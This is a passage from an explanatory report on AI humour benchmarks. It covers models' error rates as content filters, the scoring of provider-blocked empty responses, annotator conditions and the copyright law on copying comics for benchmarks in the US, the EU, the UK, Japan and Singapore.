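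Based on the English scores, a team using GPT-5.2 as its only filter would catch about 57 of the 100 violating images in the earlier example and flag about 1,410 acceptable ones. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but a team should still measure error rates on its own images before letting a model delete any.

### When a model gives no answer

Commercial models sometimes return an empty response because the provider has blocked the request. Sharshar and colleagues counted every empty response as "harmful". They first state this rule for Gemini, but their breakdown also covers the GPT models. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no answer for nine of the 6,005 images and Gemini 3 Pro for 18, so the rule could change either model's overall accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points.

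The paper's explanation that Gemini 3 Pro more often treats harmful jokes as benign fits the figures much better than its suggestion that stricter safeguards contributed to the model's lower scores. 18 images can't explain a gap of 5 points in English and 14 in Arabic. The rule would also have increased the share of harm caught, which is where Gemini 3 Pro did worst.

The rule could matter more in another benchmark. A model whose provider blocked every request would score 100% on detecting harmful images without classifying any of them. On a joke-explanation test, an empty response normally counts as wrong, so a model that can explain dark humour could get a low score because of its provider's filter. Benchmarks can avoid both problems by reporting the number of empty responses and giving scores with and without them.

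### The people who look at the images

Ryan and colleagues paid their eight annotators $20 an hour, where the local minimum wage was $9. Annotators could skip individual comics or withdraw from the work. Each labelled 700 comics, only a small share of which were dark.

The seven annotators of *Harm or Humor* had much more to do, as each labelled all 10,207 items. Of these, 5,522 ended up labelled "harmful". At ten seconds per item, the work would take each annotator about 28 hours. Sharshar and colleagues obtained informed consent, warned the annotators about the content and told them they could withdraw without penalty. They describe the annotators as volunteers and don't mention pay.

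When seven people label everything, their majority is more reliable than a pair's. The annotators agreed 89.4% of the time on whether an image was harmful, and the paper reports a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.84. If 89.4% is the average agreement between two annotators, kappa can't exceed 0.79, so the team may have calculated the percentage differently, but agreement is high either way.

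Other people might disagree about which jokes are offensive, despite the high agreement among the annotators. All seven annotators were native Arabic speakers, and five lived in the Middle East or North Africa, but they also labelled the English jokes. A majority label also doesn't show whether the vote was 7–0 or 4–3. Ryan and colleagues plan to publish individual annotations as well as final labels, which would let users treat divided votes with more caution.

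Annotators can more easily use their right to withdraw if the team has planned for it. If one of seven annotators leaves, the remaining six can tie 3–3. A team can train a replacement in advance, or give each image to three people from a larger group, so that anyone can skip an image without leaving it unlabelled.

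## Is copying images for a benchmark fair use in the United States?

A team has to copy images before it can filter or annotate them. The copyright in a comic normally belongs to the person who drew it, who in the US controls copying, adaptation, distribution to the public and public display. Without permission, the team has to rely on fair use, a defence that permits some copying and depends on four factors in the Copyright Act. No US court appears to have ruled on copying pictures to test an AI model, so the best guidance comes from rulings on other uses, especially AI training.

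### Six acts of copying

Courts judge each use separately. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court explained that the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. Suppose a university team takes 1,000 complete comics by 100 artists from public web pages, without permission, and charges nothing for the benchmark. It does six things that may need permission:

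- It downloads the comics.
- It stores them, including in backups.
- It shows them to annotators. Eight people on a project are probably not "the public", but each annotator's computer may hold another copy.
- It sends them to a company's model, which puts copies on the company's servers.
- It prints a few in a paper.
- It redistributes the files so that others can run the test.

Redrawing the comics with an image generator, as Nandy and colleagues did for YesBut, would also involve the right to make adaptations.

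Memes have no special exemption from copyright, even when many people have reposted them. In 2024, a federal appeals court upheld a $750 award against former congressman Steve King's campaign committee for using the photograph behind the "Success Kid" meme to ask for donations.

### The four factors

**Purpose and character of the use.** A court asks whether the copy serves a different purpose from the original, which lawyers call a transformative use, and whether the use is commercial. An artist publishes a comic to amuse people, and the team copies it to measure a model. This difference helps the team, as does charging nothing. But copying for research isn't always fair use. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), an appeals court ruled against an oil company whose scientist had photocopied journal articles for his files, partly because publishers already sold licences for such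 copies.

**Nature of the work.** Creative works get more protection than factual ones, so this factor favours the artists. It seldom decides a case.

Fair use depends partly on how much of a work is copied, and the team copies every comic in full. Courts allow this if the purpose requires it, as they did when Google scanned whole books to make them searchable but showed users only short extracts. The test needs whole comics because a model can't explain a two-panel joke from one panel, but a paper describing the test doesn't need to reproduce all 1,000.

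To assess the **effect on the market**, a court considers what would happen to the artist's sales and licences if many people did the same thing. A private test is unlikely to draw readers away from an artist, but a public folder of full-size comics might. The folder would also undercut any artist who wants to sell a licence for this use.

Courts weigh the factors together without a formula, and the person who copied must show that the use was fair. The table applies the factors to the six acts. It has no column for the nature of the work because that factor favours the artist in every row. The last column is only an estimate.

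| Act | Purpose | Amount | Market | Case for fair use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading | Research | Whole comics, which the test needs | Little harm | Fairly strong |
| Storing | Checking results; weaker if the team keeps spare images for unknown future uses | Whole comics | Little harm if access is restricted | Fairly strong, especially with a deletion date |
| Showing to annotators | Writing reference answers | Whole comics | Little harm | Strong for a small group |
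| Sending to a company's model | Running the test; weaker if the company may train on the images | Whole comics | Depends on what the company keeps | Fairly strong if the company neither keeps nor trains on them |
| Printing in a paper | Commenting on particular comics | A few comics, at reduced size | Little harm | Strong |
| Redistributing | Letting others repeat the test, but also any other use they choose | All 1,000, at full size | Possible loss of readers and licences | Doubtful |

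*Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006) supports the estimate for printing. In that case, an appeals court let a publisher reproduce concert posters at reduced size in an illustrated history of the Grateful Dead. A paper has a similar justification for printing a comic to explain a model's mistake, but not for using one as decoration.

If the copying is not fair use, an owner who registered a work in time can claim statutory damages, normally $750 to $30,000 per work, without proving a loss. If all 1,000 comics qualified, the minimum would usually be $750,000. Many web comics are probably unregistered, though. Courts must also waive these damages if employees of a non-profit educational institution copied a work reasonably believing it was fair use. The waiver refers to reproducing works, so it covers downloading them more clearly than releasing them publicly.

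### The best case for each side

The team can argue that it uses the comics to learn a fact about a model, and copyright doesn't protect facts. People don't use a benchmark to read *Garfield* for pleasure, and the test produces a score rather than a competing comic. In a May 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office similarly considered non-commercial research likely to be fair use if it doesn't lead to outputs that reproduce parts of the works.

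The artists can reply that the team wants the comics because they are funny. A search engine can index a drawing whether or not it is funny, but a humour benchmark depends on the artist's expression. The team could also ask artists for permission, which Hu and colleagues report getting from Anton Gudim and Liz Climo. Although the university charges nothing, companies use benchmark scores to improve and advertise commercial models.

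In *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), an appeals court held that *The Seinfeld Aptitude Test*, a book of 643 trivia questions about the television comedy, infringed copyright and wasn't fair use. The publisher sold the book to entertain fans, so a research benchmark has a much better claim to a different purpose. Still, the case shows that writing new questions doesn't by itself make the use of the underlying work fair.

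*A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009) also favours the team. An appeals court allowed the plagiarism checker Turnitin to store complete student essays, even though the company was commercial. The parallel with a humour benchmark is incomplete, because Turnitin used the essays only for comparison and not for what made them creative. Together, these cases support a private, non-commercial test better than a public release of the files.

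### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first US appeals ruling on AI training and fair use concerned legal summaries. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, issued it on September 29, 2026, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote the opinion.

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court opinions. Anyone may copy the opinions, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each opinion. Ross, a start-up, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from about ten million opinions. The search engine only returned existing text, so it wasn't generative AI.

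To train it, Ross needed questions matched with good and bad answers. Westlaw had refused to license its headnotes to a competitor, according to the ABA Journal. Ross then bought about 25,000 memos from a company called LegalEase, which produced them with a subcontractor. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

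Thomson Reuters claimed infringement of 21,787 headnotes. The district judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared 2,830 of them with the corresponding memo questions and original opinions. For 2,243, the question was so close to the headnote and so unlike the opinion that he thought no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. He left the rest for trial. In February 2025 he rejected the fair use defense for those 2,243, and the Third Circuit has upheld that decision.

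Ross argued that the headnotes weren't original enough for copyright. The court disagreed, because an editor had to decide which points of law mattered and how to express them. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the court left open whether a headnote that copies an opinion word for word would qualify, since none of the 2,243 headnotes was a verbatim copy.

On fair use, Ross's best argument was that its customers never saw a headnote. The court looked at the purpose of the training. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product that did the same, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". By Brinsa's account, the court distinguished Google's book scanning because Google's search tool had a different purpose from the books and could lead readers to buy them. It also distinguished older cases that allowed programmers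 to copy code to make software work together. Those programmers had to copy, whereas Ross could have written its questions from the free opinions, and the court wrote that ease, unlike necessity, "is not a justification for copying".

The largely factual nature of the headnotes slightly favoured Ross, but the amount copied didn't. Ross pointed out that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, which matches the 21,787 in the lawsuit. The court replied that Ross had taken more than it needed and that each headnote was a complete work. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developers’ Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI* explains that in the district court, Bibas had decided the amount factor in Ross's favour because none of the headnotes appeared in its output.

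The effect on the market counted heavily against Ross, which had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw and won over some law firms. At the June hearing, Ross's lawyer opened by citing *ASTM v. UpCodes*, a fair-use ruling from the same court in April 2026, but it didn't save Ross. The Third Circuit (2026) transcript shows that Judge Restrepo asked about market harm moments after the lawyer began speaking.

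What the ruling means for markets in AI data is less clear. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), Bibas had held that harm to a potential market for training data was enough. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reads the appeals ruling as rejecting fair use wherever such a market exists or is emerging. That seems too broad. In its own summary, the court relies on Ross's similar purpose and its plan to compete directly, and Brinsa also describes the market harm as substitution for Westlaw.

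### Reactions and the request for a rehearing

Authors Alliance, a group for authors who want their work widely read, criticised the ruling within days. Its article *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court did a disservice to fair use and misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording if there are only a few ways to express the idea. The merger argument has some force for headnotes, because an editor has few ways to state a point of law accurately in a sentence or two. It would hardly help a benchmark team, since an artist can draw a joke about ducks in many ways.

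The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, welcomes the court's approach and wants it applied more widely. Writing for the group, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the reasoning threatens companies that train generative models. The focus on final purpose supports this view, because a model trained on news articles may also compete with them. But Jahner (2026) points out in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's product wasn't generative, used material less creative than that in the lawsuits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and competed more directly with its source.

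The case isn't over. In early October, Ross said it planned to ask the Supreme Court to review it, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026). A few days later, Ross asked to extend to November 3 its deadline for requesting a rehearing by all the Third Circuit's judges, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). It has since requested that rehearing, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

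### What the Ross ruling means for a benchmark

The main reasons Ross lost don't apply to the university team. The team doesn't sell comics, and its benchmark doesn't replace them. A court could distinguish the case on those grounds alone, and courts outside the Third Circuit don't have to follow it.

Some of the reasoning does apply. A team can't defend its copying just by saying that nobody sees the images, because a court may ask what the test is ultimately for. If a company privately tests a model it plans to sell as a comic generator, the final purpose is much closer to the artists' own. The team also can't rely on having copied only ten strips from a series of thousands, since each strip is probably a complete work, like each headnote.

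The court's remark about ease is harder to apply. Scraping is easier than asking 100 artists for permission or commissioning new comics. But Ross had a free substitute that would have worked, and a team testing whether models understand published humour may not have one. The team has a stronger argument that copying was necessary if its test depends on famous comics than if any competent drawing would do.

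How a team obtains the images also matters. Brinsa describes a footnote in which the court recounts that Ross tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login and that employees hid who they worked for. The court said this weighed against Ross, to the extent that good faith still counts in fair use. A team that creates fake accounts to collect comics would have the same problem. Hiring a contractor may not help, since Ross didn't dispute on appeal that it was responsible for LegalEase's copying.

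The closest parallel to Ross may be copying another benchmark's annotations. Like a headnote, an explanation of a meme is a short text whose writer had to decide what mattered and how to say it. A company that copied MemeBench's explanations to build a rival test would be using them for their original purpose.

### Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on whether training language models on books is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative" and ruled that it was fair use. He also allowed Anthropic to scan print books it had bought. But the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books to build a permanent library, and he held that later training didn't excuse the downloading.

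Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, which had also used pirated books. He treated the downloads as part of the training, so they shared its transformative purpose. Meta won largely because the 13 authors suing it had little evidence of market harm. Chhabria thought other authors might succeed by showing that a model floods the market with competing books. Alsup had rejected that argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching children to write well creates competition for authors.

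The theory of a flooded market is hard to apply to a test, which produces answers and scores. Artists may worry more that a released benchmark could become training data, in which case the theory might apply to whoever trained on it. Both judges also refused to count lost fees for training licences as market harm, unlike Bibas in the Ross case. If courts also refuse to count lost fees for testing licences, artists will lose one of their better arguments.

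The judges' disagreement about pirated copies affects how a team should collect comics. A public post by the artist is a much safer source than a leaked copy of a subscriber-only comic, especially under Alsup's approach. Alsup's objection to a permanent library also suggests that a team should delete the images it rejects. If it downloads 5,000 comics and uses 1,000, the other 4,000 serve no research purpose once the selection is final, though the team can keep a list of their web addresses.

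Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Mills reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026. It resolved the claims over pirated copies, since Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use, though Mills describes it as setting a price for training on unlicensed material. A settlement doesn't bind other courts, and a price for pirated books is weak evidence about comics that anyone can view for free.

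### Links and embedded images

Publishing a list of web addresses avoids redistributing the images, but it doesn't change the legal status of the copies the team made for its own test. Anyone who downloads images from the list makes new copies and needs their own legal justification.

The law is less settled on embedding, in which a page shows an image loaded from another website. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon.com* (2007), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, adopted the "server test", under which a website displays a copy only if the image is stored on its own server. The court applied the test again in *Hunley v. Instagram* (2023), in which photographers objected to news sites embedding their Instagram posts.

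Several judges elsewhere have rejected the server test. In *Goldman v. Breitbart* (2018), a federal judge in New York held that news sites could infringe the display right by embedding tweets that contained a photograph of Tom Brady. Another judge of that court agreed in *Nicklen v. Sinclair* (2021), a case about a video of a starving polar bear. Both judges reasoned that the Copyright Act defines displaying a work as showing a copy of it, and doesn't require the person who shows it to possess the copy.

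A benchmark file that contains only image addresses shows no image, so it should be safe from this argument under either approach. A web page that automatically displays the images at those addresses may not be safe, and a dataset-hosting site might generate such a preview without the team noticing. Linking to unauthorised copies carries a further risk, because someone who knowingly helps others infringe can sometimes be liable too. Linking to the artist's own post reduces that risk and keeps the artist's name attached to the image.

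### Breaking a platform's terms

An artist can sue over copying. A social network usually can't, because its users keep the copyright in their posts, but it can sue for breach of contract. Fair use is a defence only to the infringement claim, so a team could have a good fair use defence against Gudim and still face a claim from X, whose terms forbid scraping. Conversely, a team with a platform's permission to use its API could still face a claim from the artist, because that permission doesn't necessarily cover copying the artist's work.

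Scraping can breach a website's user agreement even if it doesn't break anti-hacking law. In the best-known scraping case, a data company called hiQ collected public profiles from LinkedIn. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit held that this probably didn't break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, because anyone could view the profiles without a password. Later that year, a district judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

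Platforms have also lost contract claims against scrapers. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a judge held that the terms of Facebook and Instagram didn't forbid a company from scraping public pages while logged out. In *X v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge Alsup rejected claims over the scraping of public posts because he found that X was trying to control the copying of its users' works, which conflicted with federal copyright law. Courts disagree on when copyright law overrides a contract, so a team can't count on this defence.

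In another 2024 ruling, a judge dismissed X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had scraped posts for its research reports on hate speech. X claimed millions of dollars in lost advertising, but the judge found that it was trying to punish the organisation for what it had published. Researchers collecting comics for a benchmark would rarely provoke a platform in this way, but they also couldn't rely on the same free-speech argument if the platform objected only to the scraping.

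Logging in weakens a team's position because it makes it harder to deny having accepted the terms. Getting around a technical barrier can also lead to a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing measures that control access to copyrighted works. Courts disagree about whether fair use is a defence to such a claim. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers included one when they sued Anthropic in October 2026. A team that collects public pages while logged out, at a modest speed and without evading blocks, avoids most of these problems, though the platform may still object.

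## What do European and other copyright laws allow researchers to copy?

European copyright law lists specific kinds of copying that need no permission instead of providing a general defence like fair use, so a team has to find an exception for each thing it does with a comic. The most useful for bulk copying are the two "text and data mining" exceptions in the EU's copyright directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). A directive takes effect through national laws, so a team in Hamburg relies on the German version of these exceptions.

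### Articles 3 and 4

The directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, such as patterns or trends.

Article 3 lets research organisations, such as universities, and cultural heritage institutions, such as museums, copy works to mine them for scientific research. A research organisation must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a state-recognised public-interest mission. It may work with companies and use their tools, but it doesn't qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and can get preferential access to its results. A university lab should therefore still qualify if it takes a grant from an AI developer, but an institute that the developer controls may not.

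Article 4 lets anyone, including a company, copy works for mining unless the copyright owner opts out. Owners can't opt out of Article 3, and contract terms that conflict with it are unenforceable, a protection Article 4 lacks. Under the preamble, member states should not require payment to artists for either kind of mining.

Both articles require lawful access to the work. Under the preamble, lawful access covers anything freely available online, along with subscriptions and open-access content. A comic on an artist's public page therefore qualifies, but one copied by getting around a paywall probably doesn't. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that a Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno in July 2026. Suno had scraped songs from YouTube by circumventing download restrictions, and the court found that it didn't have lawful access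 to them.

An unauthorised repost of a comic on a public page is freely available, but the directive doesn't make clear whether access to it is lawful. A team can avoid the question by collecting comics from the artist's own account.

Article 3 also gives a European university a better answer to X's ban on scraping than an American university has. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The New Copyright Directive*, the lawful-access requirement doesn't let owners use their terms to rule out mining. X could reply that its terms restrict access to the site, not mining. Szkalej (2025) argues in *The Paradox of Lawful Text and Data Mining* that the requirement can force researchers to ask for permission and may even make the exception unusable. Article 3 also allows proportionate measures to protect the systems that host the works, so a site could block a scraper that overloads it.

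### Kneschke v. LAION

The leading European case on building an image dataset concerns a photograph that Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, had put online through a stock photo agency. In 2021, the non-profit LAION downloaded it from the agency's website while building LAION-5B. A program checked whether the picture matched its caption. If it did, LAION added the link and caption to the dataset, but not the picture itself.

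According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, the agency had used ordinary language to ban automated downloading, both in its terms and in the website's source code. Kneschke sued over the download, not the published link.

IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024) reports that LAION relied on three exceptions. The Hamburg regional court rejected the one for temporary copies because LAION had deliberately downloaded the picture to analyse it. But the court dismissed the claim on September 27, 2024, because the German version of Article 3 allowed the copying as scientific research.

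The court therefore didn't have to decide whether the agency's ban was a valid opt-out from Article 4, although it seemed inclined to think it was. A Munich lawyer quoted in PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024) expected photographers to find this troubling, since Kneschke couldn't have prevented the use even if he had opted out properly.

Kneschke appealed and lost again on December 10, 2025. The court's press release, Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), gives two independent reasons. The first is that the general exception applied after all. The agency's ban counted as Kneschke's own because he had used the agency to market his pictures. But German law requires such a ban to be machine-readable, and this one wasn't at the time of the download.

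The second reason is that the research exception applied. The appeal court held that building a dataset can itself be applied research if the work is methodical, verifiable and meant to produce knowledge later. Commercial developers could also use LAION-5B, but this made no difference because no company had a decisive influence over LAION.

The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for such disputes, heard the case on September 3, 2026, but did not rule that day. According to *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute, presiding judge Thomas Koch confirmed that the download was a reproduction, leaving open whether an exception justified it. He also stressed that the case concerned only the creation of the dataset, regardless of whether anyone later trained a model on it.

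The court is due to announce its decision on December 17, 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). The case may continue after that, because if the meaning of the directive is unclear, the judges have to refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice and wait for its answer.

Kneschke's case against LAION is a closer parallel to a benchmark than the American cases are. Like LAION, a benchmark team downloads pictures, checks them with software and might publish only links and text. If the appeal ruling stands, a university can rely on Article 3 for these steps even if companies later use the benchmark. But Kneschke didn't challenge showing pictures to annotators or running a test on them, so the case won't directly settle whether a team may do those things.

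### Is testing a model "text and data mining"?

Removing duplicates almost certainly counts as mining. A program analyses two pictures to find out whether they match, much as LAION's program compared a picture with its caption. An automatic content filter works in a similar way.

It is less clear whether the definition covers running the finished test. It seems to, because the model analyses each comic automatically and the result is information. A copyright owner could object that this information is about the model and not the comics, since the team's annotators have already explained each joke. But the definition doesn't require the information to be about the works, so the team has the better argument on the wording.

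The number of images could also matter. Kneschke's lawyer told the Federal Court that comparing one picture with one caption isn't mining, because mining means evaluating large amounts of data. The directive's preamble gives this some support by describing mining as a way to process "large amounts of information". If the court agrees, a benchmark of 1,000 comics might be too small to count as mining. But the German statute expressly covers the analysis of a single work as well as several, and LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of mining.

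A recent opinion on AI training also helps benchmark teams. In *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian publisher complained that Google's Gemini chatbot had used its news articles. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave his opinion on November 3, 2026. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considers training a language model generally permissible under the mining exception. If training counts as mining, testing a model without changing it presumably does too.

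The opinion isn't binding, though, and the judges may never rule on this point. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advises them not to answer the questions about training because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He also warns that some of his views on such hypothetical matters are provisional.

A Munich court held that the mining exception didn't cover the copies of song lyrics that ChatGPT had memorised, because the copies left in the model no longer served any analysis. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court distinguished this from LAION's dataset. A benchmark test leaves no copy in the model unless the provider trains on the images it receives, which is another reason to check the provider's terms before sending images.

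Human annotation isn't automated, so it doesn't fit the definition by itself. The team can argue that the annotations prepare the images for an automated test. Otherwise the team needs another exception, and research exceptions vary between European countries.

### Keeping, sharing and publishing the images

A university may keep its copies for scientific research, including to verify results, if it stores them securely. Article 3 sets no time limit, so if another group disputes a score two years later, the university can check it against the original images.

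Under Article 4, a company may keep copies only as long as it needs them for mining. It could argue that it mines the comics again whenever it tests a new model, but a court might not accept this as a reason to keep them forever.

Neither article allows a team to publish the images. Both are exceptions to the reproduction right and to certain rights in databases and press publications, and Article 4 also covers software. Neither is an exception to the separate right to communicate a work to the public. This omission looks deliberate, because the directive's exception for digital teaching covers both reproduction and communication. In *Key Issues* (2026), sent to the European Commission in October, the open-licensing non-profit Creative Commons asks for Article 3 to cover publishing research datasets so that others can reproduce results.

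Under the directive, peer review and joint research fall under an older, optional exception. Germany uses this option in section 60d of its Copyright Act. Non-commercial researchers may share the copies they made for mining with a defined group of people for joint research, and with individual outsiders who check the quality of the research. They must end this access when the joint work or the check is finished.

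A German team could therefore give 1,000 comics to named partners at another university, or to a peer reviewer who wants to rerun the test. Employed annotators may belong to the defined group if they take part in the research, but this is harder to argue for hundreds of anonymous crowd workers. A download page open to anyone who ticks a box saying "I am a researcher" probably doesn't qualify, because nobody has defined the group in advance, and posting the files publicly on Hugging Face certainly doesn't.

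European countries generally allow quotation for purposes such as criticism. This can cover printing a whole picture, such as a comic, in a paper that discusses it and credits the artist.

### How artists opt out

Rightsholders must opt out of Article 4 expressly and in an appropriate way, which for public web pages means a machine-readable one. The directive doesn't specify a format, and artists have several to choose from.

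**Plain-language terms** are the most disputed. The preamble lists a website's terms and conditions as an example of machine-readable means, but a simple scraper can't easily interpret a sentence written for people. That may be why the two Hamburg courts leaned in different directions. The appeal court assessed the ban as of 2021, before language models that can read such terms were widely available. A court might treat the same sentence as machine-readable if a company ignored it in 2026, so a company relying on Article 4 should check the terms as well as the code.

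A robots.txt file is easy for programs to read, but it typically blocks crawlers by name. In 2024, an Amsterdam court held that news publishers who had used the file to block a few named AI crawlers had not validly opted out against a media-monitoring company whose crawler wasn't on the list. Blocking every crawler would avoid this problem but could also remove an artist's site from search engines. The file is also little help to artists on a social network, because only the network's operator can edit it.

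**Metadata** can express a more precise choice. The IPTC standard, which photographers use to store captions and credits inside image files, has a field for permitting or prohibiting data mining. The artist controls this field, and it stays in unchanged copies of the file. But many social networks remove metadata from uploads, and screenshots don't preserve it. Another format, the TDM Reservation Protocol, puts the opt-out in a file on the website or in the information that its server sends with each page. An artist who posts only on X therefore can't set it, just as they can't set robots.txt.

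Creative Commons complains that there is no agreed standard for opting out and that scrapers ignore existing tools such as robots.txt. It proposes a standard and an EU register of opt-outs. A register could help with reposts if pictures could be looked up by their content, for example by perceptual hash, since an artist can't add a notice to every copy that other people post.

It is also unclear whether X can use its terms to opt out on behalf of the people who post there. In principle, Kneschke benefited from his agency's ban because the agency marketed his pictures. A cartoonist who posts on X hasn't hired the company to sell drawings, so a court could decide differently.

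### Linking to lawful and unlawful copies

A team that can't publish the images may still be able to publish links to them. In *Svensson* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that linking to a work that its owner has made freely available online needs no permission, because the link doesn't reach a new audience. Links that bypass a paywall aren't covered. The court also held in *VG Bild-Kunst* (2021) that embedding a picture needs permission if it gets around the owner's technical measures against embedding.

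The law treats rehosting differently. In *Renckhoff* (2018), a school had posted on its website a pupil's presentation that included a photograph of Córdoba copied from a travel site. The court held that the school needed the photographer's permission, even though anyone could see the picture for free on the travel site. The same rule would apply to a benchmark team that copied public comics to its own server and offered them for download.

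The main case on linking to unlawful copies is *GS Media* (2016), about a Dutch website that linked to leaked *Playboy* photographs. The court held that such a link infringes copyright if the person who posts it knows, or ought to know, that the copy is unlawful. If the person links for profit, the court presumes that they knew. A university that publishes a benchmark for free doesn't face this presumption, but a company might. Both should remove a link once an artist tells them that it leads to an unauthorised copy.

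On September 17, 2026, the Hamburg regional court ruled for a photographer in a dispute over Pinterest. Albrecht (2026), in *LG Hamburg*, reports that pinning or repinning a photograph there without permission can infringe the photographer's right to make it available to the public. A team that links to a stranger's pin may therefore be linking to an unlawful copy. This risk affects benchmarks that use Pinterest, which Hu, Liang and their colleagues list as a source for their YesBut collections.

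### The United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore

Outside the EU, the rules differ most on commercial use and on sharing copies. This table compares the statutes:

| Rule | Who may copy | Commercial use | Opt-out | Giving copies to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3 | Research organisations and heritage institutions | In partnerships with companies | No | Left to national law |
| EU, Article 4 | Anyone with lawful access | Yes | Yes | Not covered |
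| UK, section 29A | Anyone with lawful access | No | No | Only with the owner's permission |
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Anyone | Yes | No | Yes, if not for enjoyment |
| Singapore, section 244 | Anyone with lawful access | Yes | No | To verify results or for joint research |

The UK's exception allows copying for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research. Researchers have to credit the source unless this is impractical. Contract terms can't override the exception. Giving a copy to anyone else without the owner's permission is an infringement, so the exception may allow a British team to run its test but not to send the images to a reviewer. In late 2024, the British government proposed a broader exception that would cover companies and let owners opt out, but it backed away after artists protested.

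Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act allows people to use a work in any way necessary if they don't intend to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses, or to let others enjoy them. It lists data analysis as an example and excludes uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. Running a model on comics to measure its score fits this rule well, because a company doing so isn't reading the comics for pleasure. Annotators have to understand the jokes, but they do so to label them.

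A public folder of comics fits the exception much less well because people could read the comics for fun. Under 2024 guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, the exception does not apply if enjoyment is one of several purposes. Calling the folder a dataset for data analysis would therefore not be enough to qualify.

Singapore's rule comes closest to what a benchmark team needs. Section 244 of its Copyright Act allows copying for "computational data analysis", including by companies, and contract terms can't exclude it. The team may give copies to others to verify its results or to do joint research, but may not use them for anything else. It may normally copy an unauthorised repost only if it doesn't know that the repost infringes copyright. A team that sees another user's watermark over a cartoonist's signature would struggle to claim ignorance.

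### Teams, annotators and users in different countries

Copyright law is national, so one benchmark can fall under several countries' laws at once. Suppose a Hamburg university collects comics for a benchmark that anyone in the world can download. German law covers the collecting, UK law covers copies on the computers of annotators in Manchester who explain the comics, and US law, including fair use, covers copies on the American servers that run the model.

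The directive settles which country's law applies to online teaching across borders, but not to text and data mining. If a school shows works to its pupils through a secure network, the use legally takes place only in the school's country. Articles 3 and 4, which cover mining, have no such rule, so universities in Germany and France that share a collection have to check both countries' laws. Creative Commons wants a mandatory research exception across the EU, partly to make such collaboration easier.

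A team can reduce the copyright problem by keeping the images on one server and letting annotators view them in a browser. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Meltwater* (2014), a case from the UK, that the temporary copies a browser makes while someone views a web page need no permission. Sending each annotator the image files creates permanent copies, which are harder to justify.

Moving the copying abroad doesn't necessarily keep it out of European courts. In the Suno case, LG München I (2026), the Munich regional court decided claims over six songs, including "Daddy Cool". According to The Freelance, the court considered training that took place in the United States and spent 30 pages on fair use before finding infringement there. But Getty Images' British case against Stability AI failed partly because of where the training took place.

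Publishing the files on a website also raises the question of which countries' laws apply, because people can visit it from anywhere. Recent EU legislation often depends on whether a service targets people in the EU. But according to The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement*, Szpunar suggested in an earlier streaming case, which ended without a judgment, that access to the work from the EU might be enough. On that view, an American team that posts comics on a public website might have to comply with European law even if it never intended to reach Europeans.

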